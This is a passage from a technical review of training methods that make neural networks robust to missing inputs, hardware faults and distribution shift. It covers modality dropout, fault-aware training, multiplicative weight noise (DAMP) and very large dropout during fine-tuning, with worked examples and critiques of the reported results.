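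Removing the history altogether isn't always safe. *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a planner without any history failed in turns. Hiding the history only occasionally at least keeps the information available. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) lists this approach among the remedies for over-reliance, and *CoPlanner* (2025) drops short-term trajectory information at a rate of 0.5 for the same purpose.

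### Inputs that go missing for a reason

Modality dropout usually removes inputs without regard to the patient or the scene, but real inputs often go missing for reasons related to what the model is trained to predict. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) found no eligible discharge summary for 35 per cent of patients in one set of hospital records, and notes that clinicians' decisions affect which other inputs exist. According to *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (2025), brain scans in a major Alzheimer's dataset are often missing for patients with advanced dementia because of enrolment restrictions. A missing scan is a sign of severe illness in that dataset, but in an ordinary clinic it may be a sign of health, because the doctor saw no need for one.

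Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, and doctors order a scan for 90 per cent of the ill patients and 30 per cent of the healthy ones. Of the 480 patients with scans, 56 per cent are ill, compared with 6 per cent of the 520 without. If researchers train a network only on the patients with scans and drop scans at random, it learns a 56 per cent base rate of illness for patients without a scan. It would greatly overestimate the risk for patients who were never scanned.

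Training on all 1,000 patients helps, but the choice of placeholder matters. If dropped scans and scans that never existed share one placeholder, a drop rate of 0.2 raises the proportion of ill patients among those with that placeholder from 6 to 14 per cent. Separate placeholders keep the two groups apart, and Nizam and colleagues use them for survival prediction and hospital records. But the placeholder for a scan that never existed then appears only for patients who really had no scan, so dropping scans during training does less to prepare the network for those patients. Nizam and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may not prioritise the patterns of missing inputs that are common in clinics.

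Random dropout prepares a network better for a broken scanner. If every patient should have had a scan and some files are lost at random, 30 per cent of the patients without one are ill, and a network that treats a missing scan as a sign of health will underestimate their risk. The reasons for missing inputs can also change after deployment. *ICYM2I* (2025) warns that doctors may order a test more often once it seems informative, which changes which patients go without it. The paper's correction for missing inputs assumes that whether an input is missing depends only on recorded information. That assumption fails if doctors order tests because of suspicions they don't record.

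A robot's gripper can block the camera's view of an object just as it closes around the object, when the image matters most. Shikada and colleagues' test blanks the image at random times spread evenly over the task, so it probably underestimates the harm from a gripper blocking the view for the same total time.

Researchers could test some of this on inputs that are actually missing. Zafar and colleagues started with about 9,000 complaints and kept the 3,595 they could match with both sensor readings and fault codes, before narrowing these to engine faults. Many of the rejected complaints presumably lacked one of the two records, as future complaints will. If those complaints have reliable labels, they would test the network better than deleting inputs at random from complete cases.

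## Injecting faults and noise into weights and activations

Errors in the chip that runs a network can also damage the network internally. Engineers simulate these errors during training to prepare networks for unreliable hardware. Other researchers add noise to the weights or activations of networks that run on reliable hardware, hoping it can substitute for changes to the input. If it can, training with internal noise might help with distribution shifts that nobody thought to simulate.

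### What a bit flip does

When a charged particle strikes a chip, it can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back without causing permanent damage. Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2023), in *ISimDL*, call this a transient fault. Many programs store each weight or activation as 32 bits. One gives the sign, eight give an exponent, and the other 23 give the digits, called the mantissa:

value = ± mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127).

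The harm depends almost entirely on which bit flips. The number 0.5 has a mantissa of 1 and a stored exponent of 126, so flipping the lowest exponent bit changes it to 1, while flipping the highest changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38.

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the mantissa | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Second-highest bit of the exponent | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

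Dropout imitates the flip in the third row almost exactly, since it replaces the number with zero. It has no equivalent of the flip in the last row, because it at most divides a surviving activation by 1 − q. Chips that store weights as small whole numbers limit how far a value can jump. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a weight that changes from 0101 to 1101 in binary, or from 5 to 13 if unsigned.

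Such faults are rare on any one device. Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, put the rate for a modern graphics processor at about one error every three to four years. But ten million cars, each running one such processor continuously, would have nearly 8,000 errors a day in total.

### Training with simulated faults

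Fault-aware training injects faults while the network learns, so that its weights adjust to them. Colucci and colleagues describe a version that first trains the network to a chosen accuracy, then injects faults as training continues. Most random faults have no visible effect, so the network learns little from them. Their program estimates how much each weight, activation and bit matters to the output and samples the important ones more often. It finds harmful faults with up to 15 times the precision of random sampling.

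Cavagnero and colleagues also found that single bit flips made no difference to training. They instead imitated the damage that a fault leaves after it has spread through a convolution, where one wrong bit can corrupt a large part of the output. Earlier particle-beam experiments and detailed chip simulations had measured the shapes and sizes of this damage. They trained ResNet44, a standard 44-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with a hundred classes.

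1. Pick one convolutional or fully connected layer at random.
2. Choose 75 per cent of the images in the batch.
3. For those images, corrupt a random block of the layer's output in some of its channels.
4. Draw the size of the error between zero and the number of the current pass through the data, so that errors can grow from 1 to 100 over the whole of training.
5. Compute the loss from the corrupted activations and update the weights as usual.

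Over 100 passes through 50,000 images, this makes 3.75 million faults. Training took about 70 minutes instead of 50.

They combined this training with two changes to the network. The first caps every activation at 6, so that a huge wrong value can't spread far through the network. The second applies the cap before batch normalisation instead of after it. In the usual order, a few enormous activations distort the averages that the normalisation layers collect during training, which harms the network even when no fault occurs.

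Without protection, faults lowered accuracy by more than 15 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The cap alone recovered about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. Adding fault training to the capped network brought only a "very limited" improvement. When Cavagnero and colleagues also changed the order of the layers, accuracy under faults rose by up to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100, apparently compared with the unprotected network. The complete method reduced wrong answers due to faults on CIFAR-10 from more than 37.5 per cent to 3.7 per cent. On intact hardware, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 only slightly, from 69.53 to 69.48 per cent.

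These figures don't measure how much the simulated faults contributed. The experimenters added the three ingredients one after another and never tried the new layer order without fault training. The gain from the last step might therefore come from the new order alone or, as they believe, the order might allow fault training to work.

Training used only blocks of damage, but the tests also included single wrong values and lines. In a second set of tests, the researchers injected faults into individual processor instructions, a slower and more realistic method that lets the damage spread by itself. The protected network made almost no mistakes after single bit flips. When random values replaced the results of a whole group of parallel calculations, it made about a third as many mistakes as the unprotected network on CIFAR-100 and less than a tenth as many on CIFAR-10. Some protection therefore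 carried over to hardware faults that training had not simulated directly, although the cap on activations could account for much of it.

### Older and newer fault training

In the 1990s, before dropout was introduced, researchers trained networks with random changes to the weights, called synaptic noise, hoping to improve both accuracy and fault tolerance. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (Duddu, Rao and Balas, 2019) cites a later analysis showing that training with noisy weights or injected faults amounts to adding an L2 penalty to the squared loss. If that is all such training does, an engineer could get the same protection from weight decay without simulating faults or noise.

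Their own experiment shows that ordinary regularisation can make a network much more tolerant of faults. They simulated permanent faults that leave a weight or activation stuck at zero, using the same binary masks as dropout. A faulty chip can therefore cause a deployed network to lose units much as dropout does in training. With half the parameters of the fully connected layers stuck at zero, a regularised network was 84.8 per cent accurate and an unregularised one 54.5 per cent. A fair test of fault training should therefore use a well-regularised network for comparison.

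Recent methods tolerate more faults. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) trains networks with three-bit or four-bit weights to tolerate stuck bits. It rounds each weight to the nearest value that the faulty memory can hold and adds a penalty designed around the faults. Networks with four-bit weights tolerated faults in up to 20 per cent of the bits on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and those with three-bit weights tolerated up to 30 per cent on CIFAR-10. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) reports better tolerance to several simultaneous bit flips and no change in accuracy without faults. It injected the same number of faults in training as in testing, but none into the 32-bit parts of the network, because large errors there made training unstable. The paper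 assumes that hardware would protect those parts.

Fault training also has practical drawbacks. *ESupNNet* (2026) points out that it can reduce accuracy on fault-free hardware, uses a lot of energy for large networks, and can't protect an already trained and validated network without retraining it.

Cavagnero and colleagues motivate their method by analogy with distribution shift. A network trained only on daytime scenes does badly at night, and darkening the training images can help, so they propose treating hardware faults the same way. They tested only ordinary CIFAR images, with and without faults, so they did not test whether fault training would help with night scenes. The other results above also concern faults rather than changed images.

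Protection against faults may not carry over to distribution shift, because much of it seems to come from stopping a few enormous values, such as an activation of 10³⁸, from spreading. Darkness or fog changes many activations by moderate amounts, and capping activations at 6 may leave most of those changes intact.

### Changing the weights instead of the input

A more direct argument for internal noise comes from Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*. They begin with a single unit that computes the weighted sum w·x = Σ w_j x_j. Suppose a corruption adds an error e_j to each input x_j. As long as no input is zero, we can move the error into the weights:

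w·(x + e) = Σ w_j (x_j + e_j) = Σ w_j (1 + e_j/x_j) x_j.

The unit therefore produces the same output on the corrupted input as it would on the clean input with each weight multiplied by 1 + e_j/x_j.

With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and inputs of 1, 2 and 4, the weighted sum is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. A corruption that adds 0.2, −0.4 and 1 to the inputs changes them to 1.2, 1.6 and 5, and the sum becomes 2.4 − 1.6 + 2.5 = 3.3. This is the same as multiplying the inputs by 1.2, 0.8 and 1.25. Multiplying the weights by those factors instead gives 2.4, −0.8 and 0.625, and with the original inputs the sum is again 2.4 − 1.6 + 2.5 = 3.3.

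The formula fails when an input is zero, because no multiplier on its weight has any effect. Fog turns a black pixel grey, but a weight on a black pixel contributes nothing however large it gets. Inputs close to zero are nearly as bad. If a pixel changes from 0.01 to 0.11, its multiplier is 11. Inside a network, zeros are very common, because the usual activation function sets all negative sums to zero. (For a single unit and a single image, one can usually get the right total by changing the weights on other inputs instead, but those changes won't generally be right for the next unit or the next image.)

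The identity also doesn't imply that random multipliers resemble real corruptions. If 100 inputs each contribute 1 to a unit's sum, brightening every input by 10 per cent raises the sum from 100 to 110. If each weight instead has an independent random multiplier with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors largely cancel and the sum typically moves by about 1, so a change of 10 would be a ten-standard-deviation event.

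Another mismatch is that Trinh and colleagues draw a separate multiplier for every weight. Since e_j/x_j depends only on the input, the identity requires the same multiplier in every unit that reads that input. Dropout on the inputs meets this requirement because it deletes a pixel for all units at once. Taken literally, their argument supports random multipliers on the inputs at least as well as on the weights.

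### A bound and an assumption

Trinh and colleagues extend the argument from one unit to a whole network in a theorem. Take any corruption that changes each image by no more than some fixed distance. The theorem says that a set of multipliers and a constant C exist such that

loss on corrupted images ≤ loss on clean images with multiplied weights + (C/2) × Σ w².

The proof approximates the loss by its slope plus a term for its curvature. It rewrites the slope part as a change to the weights and turns the curvature part into the penalty on squared weights. The proof requires a simple feedforward network and a loss whose slope doesn't change too abruptly. It also assumes the loss is convex near the current weights, which Trinh and colleagues expect at the end of training but not necessarily before.

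That last condition is a problem because each multiplier in the proof contains a fraction whose denominator is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Training pushes these slopes towards zero, so the multipliers might have to be very large near the end of training, where convexity is most plausible. Small random noise would almost never produce such large multipliers.

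Even without this difficulty, the theorem only shows that suitable multipliers exist for each corruption. It doesn't give the size of C or show that random multipliers include the suitable ones. Training with random multipliers protects against the hypothetical corruptions those multipliers simulate. To extend this protection to real corruptions such as fog and blur, the paper assumes (Assumption 2) that resisting easily simulated changes to the input also indirectly improves resistance to the real corruptions.

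The theorem assumes the disputed claim that training with simulated damage helps with other kinds of damage, so the case for the method depends on its experiments. To support the assumption, the paper cites work in which training on Gaussian noise improved performance on several other corruptions, and it reports similar transfer in its own tests. However, Geirhos and colleagues had found almost no transfer between two kinds of noise that look alike.

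### DAMP and its relation to dropout

The method is called DAMP, short for data augmentation via multiplicative perturbations. One training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of images and divide it into equal parts. The experiments used eight.
2. For each part, draw a random multiplier for every weight from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ.
3. Multiply the weights, run that part of the batch through the network, and calculate how the loss would change with each weight.
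4. Average the results over all the parts.
5. Use this average to update the original weights, and also shrink them slightly by weight decay.

At test time the network uses its weights without multipliers. Training takes about as long as usual, because drawing and multiplying random numbers takes little compute. The chosen values of σ ranged from 0.1 to 0.25. At σ = 0.1, about 95 per cent of the multipliers lie between 0.8 and 1.2.

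Trinh and colleagues describe dropout as a relative of DAMP in which the multipliers are zeros and ones and all the weights leaving a unit share one. For the linear classifiers discussed earlier, the connection is even closer. With squared loss, DAMP's average loss on one example is

(y − Σ w_j x_j)² + σ² × Σ w_j² x_j²,

which is the dropout loss with σ² in place of q/(1 − q). A σ of 0.1 corresponds to a drop rate of about 0.01, and a σ of 0.25 to about 0.06. By the standards of dropout, this is very mild noise, though DAMP applies it throughout the network.

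The same calculation suggests why the noise should be multiplicative. If we add independent noise with variance s² to each weight, the extra term is s² × Σ x_j². This term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't change which weights a linear classifier learns. In a deep network, additive noise does have an effect, but training can partly offset it by making the weights larger, which leaves the noise relatively small. Multiplicative noise can't be offset this way because it grows with the weights. This fits a comparison in the paper, where networks trained with additive noise were only slightly more robust than those trained normally and less robust than those trained with DAMP.

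### Results on images

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), DAMP had lower error than ordinary training on every corruption tested, without losing accuracy on clean images. It also consistently beat dropout. Trinh and colleagues plot these results without printing the error rates. They also compared DAMP with training directly on each corruption. On CIFAR-100, training on images with zoom blur gave better average results than DAMP, but it lowered accuracy on clean and brightened images, which DAMP did not.

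The main competing methods, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and an adaptive version called ASAM, look for the worst change to the weights instead of drawing a random one. SAM estimates which small change to the weights would raise the loss most, then updates the weights to reduce the loss after that change. ASAM allows larger changes to larger weights. Trinh and colleagues show that ASAM approximately trains against the worst multiplicative noise, so DAMP and ASAM are random and adversarial versions of the same idea, much like random deletion and FDROP for linear classifiers. Both SAM and ASAM take twice as long per pass through the data. On CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, ASAM was the best method on both clean and corrupted images, while DAMP beat SAM in most cases.

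For ImageNet, the paper reports no results for ordinary training, so dropout is the baseline. The network is ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with a drop rate of 0.05. Each figure is an error rate in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test images | Dropout | DAMP | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.6 | 23.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| Standard corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 61.7 | 58.6 | 60.2 | 58.9 |
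| Newer corruptions (Mintun and colleagues) | 61.6 | 58.7 | 60.7 | 59.2 |
| Cartoon versions of the photographs | 49.6 | 44.4 | 47.6 | 45.5 |
| Drawing versions of the photographs | 77.4 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Sketches | 78.3 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 76.4 |
| Backgrounds and textures altered by a generative model | 88.9 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| Difficult images from several collections | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.2 |
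| Unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 96.8 |

The training data included no fog, blur or drawings, so the gains are on unmatched shifts. Better accuracy on clean images can't explain them, since DAMP is 0.2 points less accurate than dropout there. The 2.9-point gain on the newer corruptions is particularly useful evidence because Mintun and colleagues designed these corruptions to be unlike the standard ones.

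The gains are modest and uneven, though. The standard corruptions add 38.1 points to the clean error with dropout and 34.8 with DAMP, so about nine tenths of the damage remains. The improvement is largest for cartoons and drawings, which are altered copies of the ordinary test photographs. It is 2 points for sketches, close to zero for altered backgrounds and difficult images, and slightly negative for the photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. This pattern roughly fits the theorem, which covers a clean image and a changed copy of it, not a new collection of images.

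The choice between DAMP and ASAM is close. DAMP has an average error of 74.2 per cent, against 74.7 per cent for ASAM, across the tests with shifted images and one with adversarial images. ASAM is 1 point better on clean images but takes twice as long to train.

DAMP's advantage over dropout is much larger for a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them by attention. After 200 passes through ImageNet, the error on standard corruptions is 66.9 per cent with dropout and 55.6 per cent with DAMP. But DAMP also lowers the clean error from 28.7 to 23.8 per cent, so about 5 of the 11.3 points could reflect a better classifier. ASAM completes only 100 passes in the same training time as DAMP but performs almost the same, with errors of 55.1 per cent on the corruptions and 24.0 per cent on clean images. These comparisons use one training run per method.

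DAMP improves on dropout by less when training uses modern image augmentation. When Trinh and colleagues trained the same transformer on blended and randomly altered images, the error on standard corruptions was 44.7 per cent with dropout and 43.2 per cent with DAMP. Across all the shifted tests, DAMP's advantage over dropout was 1.7 points for this transformer and 1.9 for a larger one. With dropout, the combination of augmentation and longer training (500 passes through the data) lowered the error on corruptions by 22 points, about twice as much as DAMP did without augmentation.

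### Noise that a network can learn to ignore

DAMP's noise has the same relative size throughout training. In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) instead let the network reduce the noise as it trains. They add an extra unit whose value is a random number, redrawn for each image, and connect it to the next layer by ordinary trainable weights. The number contains no information about the label, so training gradually shrinks those weights. At test time, they set the extra unit to zero.

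A tiny linear network illustrates the effect. It has one input x, one random number ε with variance σ², and the output w₁(w₀x + vε), where v is the weight on the noise. With half the squared error as the loss, the noise adds on average

½ × w₁² v² σ².

If w₁ = 2, v = 0.5 and σ = 1, the penalty is 0.5. Training can reduce it by shrinking v, which reduces the effect of the noise, or by shrinking w₁, which makes the output less sensitive to any change in the first layer. In larger networks, the penalty similarly discourages the loss from curving sharply as activations change. The tiny example can't show a gain in robustness, because w₁w₀ must end up equal to the correct slope, so the final network is equally sensitive to its input regardless of the noise.

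The effect depends heavily on the amount of noise. A small amount changes almost nothing. With more, the noise weights decay and the network becomes more robust. With still more, the loss first rises sharply and then recovers, which Levi and colleagues call the catapult phase. Beyond that, the network learns nothing.

Levi and colleagues tested the method mainly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and added random noise to the test pixels. Networks trained with noise nodes were more accurate on these images than networks trained with dropout at q = 0.5 or with weight decay. The best results came from attaching the node to the input and training in the catapult phase. Noise entering at the input resembles pixel noise, as they acknowledge, so the test conditions are close to the training conditions. However, the method reduces accuracy on clean images less than training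 on noisy images does. On clean images, a convolutional network reached 91.0 per cent when trained without noise, 89.0 per cent with the catapult setting, and about 84 per cent when trained directly on noisy images.

To test a change of domain, Levi and colleagues trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. In a convolutional network, noise nodes on every layer in the catapult phase gave 89.7 per cent accuracy and dropout gave 83.8. In a fully connected network, dropout did better, with 87.5 per cent against 83.3 for noise nodes. Dropout also did better against one of two adversarial attacks. Levi and colleagues don't expect their method to beat others in general on data that differ more from MNIST than USPS does, so its clearest benefit is against noise.

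### Noise in the shape of a known change

The noise in DAMP and in Levi and colleagues' networks is not tailored to any particular corruption. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether the shape of the noise matters. They drew inspiration from the cortex, where cells respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture.

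They started with a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST. To prepare it for motion blur, for example, they ran the training images through it with and without blur and recorded how the second layer's activations differed. They calculated a covariance matrix from these differences to describe how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. They then froze the first two layers and retrained the rest on clean images, while adding Gaussian noise with this covariance to the second layer. For comparison, they used unstructured noise with the same total variance, spread equally and independently across the activations. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

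| Change to the test images | No noise | Unstructured noise | Noise shaped by the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Black square over part of the image | 46% | 44% | 78% |
| Changed contrast | 23% | 16% | 49% |
| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Impulse noise | 57% | 69% | 82% |
| Elastic distortion | 79% | 79% | 77% |

Shaped noise more than doubles accuracy on blurred and rotated images, even though the retrained layers never received activations from such images. But the experimenters needed examples of the blur to shape the noise, so the training noise was effectively matched to the test.

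Each network lost most of the benefit when tested on a different natural change from the one that had shaped its noise. Noise shaped by rotation, for instance, didn't prepare the network for blur. The exceptions were pairs of similar changes, such as Gaussian and impulse noise, or brightness and snow. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images. Unlike noise shaped by natural changes, noise shaped by one adversarial attack worked about as well against several others.

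Unstructured noise is the fairest test of whether internal noise can stand in for changes nobody anticipated. In Preble and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiment, it clearly helped with impulse noise but not at all with blur, rotation or missing parts. This seems to conflict with DAMP, which improved on ordinary training for every corruption of the CIFAR images. However, Preble and colleagues added noise of a fixed size to one layer and retrained only the layers after it, whereas DAMP multiplies the weights in all layers by random noise from the start of training. Additive noise also achieved little in Trinh and colleagues' experiments, so adding noise instead of multiplying by it may explain part of the conflict. Freezing the early layers may explain another part, since a network can't learn new features to cope with blur if the layers that detect edges and textures can't change. Repeating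 the Fashion-MNIST experiment with multiplicative noise, once with the early layers frozen and once without, would separate the two explanations.

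## Dropping 90 per cent of features while fine-tuning a pre-trained network

Preble and colleagues retrained only the later layers of their network, so it could use only the features it already had. This matters less if the network has learned a great many features. Engineers now often start with a network pre-trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. In *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) used dropout to set about 90 per cent of the network's final features to zero at each step of fine-tuning. In the latest version of the paper, from February 2025, this raises accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture more than several well-established methods do. The network has all its features at test time, so the shift is unmatched.

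Dropout has been used in fine-tuning since it was introduced. Hinton and colleagues took a network pre-trained on MNIST digits without labels and fine-tuned it with drop rates of 0.5 for hidden units and 0.2 for pixels. It made about 92 errors on the test digits, compared with about 118 after ordinary fine-tuning. With dropout, a different kind of pre-trained network improved from about 94 errors to 79. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) proposes a similar method for a single training run, called late dropout, which turns dropout on only later in training. Zhang and Bottou use a much higher drop rate than Hinton and colleagues, and they test on shifted data.

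### Features that training discards

The argument for heavy dropout starts from a bias in ordinary gradient descent. According to Zhang and Bottou, a feature survives training only if it is "strongly relevant", meaning that it reduces the error beyond what all the other features in the network already achieve. For example, once a classifier can tell elephants from dogs by skin texture, ear shape hardly reduces the training error any further, so the classifier may make little use of it. Ear shape would have been useful in a pencil sketch, where the skin texture is missing.

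A feature is weakly relevant if it reduces the training error when added to some subset of the other features, even though it adds nothing to the full set. The training data are enough to find such features. Zhang and Bottou "hope" that some of them will also help when the data change.

Dropout creates random subsets of features, but only a high drop rate makes them small. Suppose any one of ten other features makes ear shape redundant. Ear shape can then reduce the error only when it survives and all ten others are dropped. At a drop rate of q = 0.5, this happens in 0.5¹¹ of training examples, or about 1 in 2,000. At q = 0.9, it happens in 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or 3.5 per cent. Beyond about q = 0.91, the share falls again because ear shape itself is rarely present.

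Zhang and Bottou illustrate the danger with an example similar to the two copies of the label, a logistic regression in which every feature predicts the label perfectly but some features are missing from the new data. Dropout, an L2 penalty, or combining classifiers that each see a random subset of the features would spread the weight across features. Gradient descent from zero would do the same if the features were identical, so the danger is greatest when they differ in size or in how easily they are learned. A more serious limitation of the example is that its shift deletes features, which is exactly what dropout simulates, whereas a sketch gives many features misleading values instead of zeros. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the benefit extends to sketches.

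### Three domains for fine-tuning and one for testing

Zhang and Bottou used four public datasets with between 9,991 and 24,788 images each. Each dataset has four domains that share the same labels. In PACS, for example, one domain contains photographs of dogs, elephants and other subjects, and another contains simple sketches of the same subjects.

1. Start with a network pre-trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, and give it a new last layer for the task.
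2. Feed in images from three of the four domains.
3. Set each number in the penultimate layer, just below the last one, to zero with probability 0.9, and multiply the survivors by 10.
4. Compute the error and update the weights as usual.
5. Choose the learning rate and similar settings by accuracy on held-out images from the same three domains.
6. Turn dropout off and test on the fourth domain.

ResNet50 has 2,048 features in its penultimate layer, so dropping 90 per cent leaves about 205 in a typical step. The other network, ViT-L-16, is a vision transformer with 304 million weights, about twelve times as many as ResNet50.

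Such heavy dropout is tolerable only if many features carry the same information. With k copies of the label and squared loss, the best weight for each copy is 1/(k + c), where c = q/(1 − q) and q is the dropout rate, and the remaining loss is c/(k + c). At q = 0.9, c is 9, so two copies leave a loss of 0.82, not much better than the loss of 1 from always predicting 0, while 200 copies leave a loss of 0.04. A pre-trained network might have redundancy similar to the 200 copies, which a network starting from random weights lacks.

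Both networks also have skip connections, which add the output of each block of layers to its input instead of replacing it. Writing f₁, f₂ and so on for the blocks, the numbers that reach the last layer are

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + …

An early block's contribution is therefore still present at the end, as one term in a sum. If one of the final numbers is 5, the sum of 2 from an early block, 1 from a middle block and 2 from the last block, then setting it to zero removes all three contributions. For this reason, Zhang and Bottou apply dropout only to the penultimate layer.

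This explanation is a little too simple. The mask can't remove the early contribution to a number and keep the late one, so it never forces the last layer to use them as alternatives. ResNet50 also has a few layers that interrupt the sum by halving the image's resolution and doubling the number of channels, so the formula strictly covers only the three blocks after the last of these layers. Vision transformers have no such interruptions, so the explanation applies to them more fully, yet the transformer gained less from dropout than ResNet50 did.

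### Comparison with ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, so their individual mistakes partly cancel. Weight averaging instead averages each weight across the networks, producing a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. This would normally produce a useless network, but networks fine-tuned from the same starting point have such similar weights that their average behaves much like their ensemble. Earlier studies had found both methods consistently better than plain fine-tuning on shifted images, so they are strong methods to compare with dropout.

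Each figure is the percentage of correct answers on the domain left out of fine-tuning. The ensembles and averages in the table combine networks from one fine-tuning run.

| Network | Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Ensemble | Dropout of about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | VLCS | 78.3 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| ResNet50 | Office-Home | 71.4 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| ResNet50 | PACS | 87.3 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
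| ResNet50 | Terra Incognita | 51.0 | 53.1 | 52.3 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | Average | 72.0 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | VLCS | 78.1 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | Office-Home | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | PACS | 85.0 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | Terra Incognita | 44.4 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 45.8 |
| ViT-L-16 | Average | 70.5 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 71.4 |

Dropout beats plain fine-tuning in seven of the eight comparisons and ties in the other, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing even though the table has no margins of error. Ensembles and weight averages that combined many runs did slightly worse than those in the table, averaging 72.5 and 72.3 for ResNet50, presumably because they pooled every run, including those with poor settings.

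The gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to the shift. With dropout, ResNet50's average error falls from 28.0 to 26.0 per cent. On Terra Incognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs from cameras at different places, ResNet50 classifies somewhere between 84 and 92 per cent of images correctly at the places it was fine-tuned on. At a new place, its accuracy is 51.0 per cent with plain fine-tuning and 53.9 per cent with dropout, so dropout probably recovers less than a tenth of the loss.

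Dropout multiplies the features it keeps by 10, which changes how the last layer's weights move, so Zhang and Bottou also tested whether a larger learning rate for that layer would give the same improvement. Making the rate ten times as large raised ResNet50's average from 72.0 to only 72.7, whereas dropout alone raised it to 74.0. Combining the two gave 74.3.

Ensembles and weight averaging also added little once the networks had been fine-tuned with heavy dropout. Zhang and Bottou take this as a sign that dropout already provides redundant features, which they believe are the main reason those methods help on shifted data. One would also expect this result if the two methods mostly reduce random variation between networks and dropout reduces it too.

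### Lower accuracy on familiar data

In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and Bottou also plotted accuracy on held-out images from the three fine-tuning domains, where ensembles did better than dropout. This is good evidence that dropout helps specifically with distribution shift.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) note in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that, across many models, accuracy on shifted data tends to rise linearly with accuracy on familiar data, so a model that is better on one is usually better on the other by a predictable amount. By that pattern, the ensembles should also have won on the fourth domain, but they lost. Dropout's advantage over ensembles therefore can't be a by-product of better ordinary accuracy, which was the worry about the film reviews. Trinh and colleagues' ImageNet results with DAMP support this conclusion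 in the same way.

Several reviewers thought the method's lower in-distribution accuracy might limit its usefulness when a classifier has to do well on both familiar and shifted data. This comes from an assessment on OpenReview, a website where conferences publish reviews, as quoted in a reader's notes that share the paper's title, *Fine Tuning with Very Large Dropout*.

It also makes the drop rate hard to choose. An engineer who picks q by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, as Zhang and Bottou did for their other settings, may well choose a lower q and miss the benefit.

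### Does dropout protect the pre-trained features?

Accuracy on familiar data would also fall if heavy dropout simply kept the network closer to its pre-trained state. Staying closer to that state might be good, because fine-tuning can damage useful features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that when the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large, fine-tuning the whole network can give lower accuracy on shifted data than training only the last layer.

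In a workshop talk, Kira (2024) showed figures for CLIP, a network pre-trained on images with captions, which can classify images without fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 67.7 to 83.7 per cent, and on a second set of similar photographs from 61.4 to 73.8 per cent. But accuracy fell from 56.8 to 43.1 per cent on artistic renditions, and from 30.6 to 21.4 per cent on photographs chosen to be difficult for classifiers. Accuracy on sketches hardly changed. A method that only prevented these losses could do very well on a test with a new domain without making features redundant.

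Whether heavy dropout prevents it is unclear. Spreading the last layer's weight over many features could reduce the pressure on each one to change. But multiplying the surviving features by 10 also multiplies the corrections that flow back through them, and those corrections continue until the end of training because the loss under such heavy dropout rarely gets close to zero.

In one experiment, Zhang and Bottou kept a pre-trained ResNet50 fixed and trained only the last layer and three lists of 2,048 multipliers, one for each of the last three blocks. The multipliers scale the blocks' outputs before the network adds them up, so the method can recombine existing features but can't create or damage any. On VLCS, it was less accurate than regular fine-tuning on the three training domains. On the fourth domain, it was competitive with regular fine-tuning and more accurate than training the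 last layer alone.

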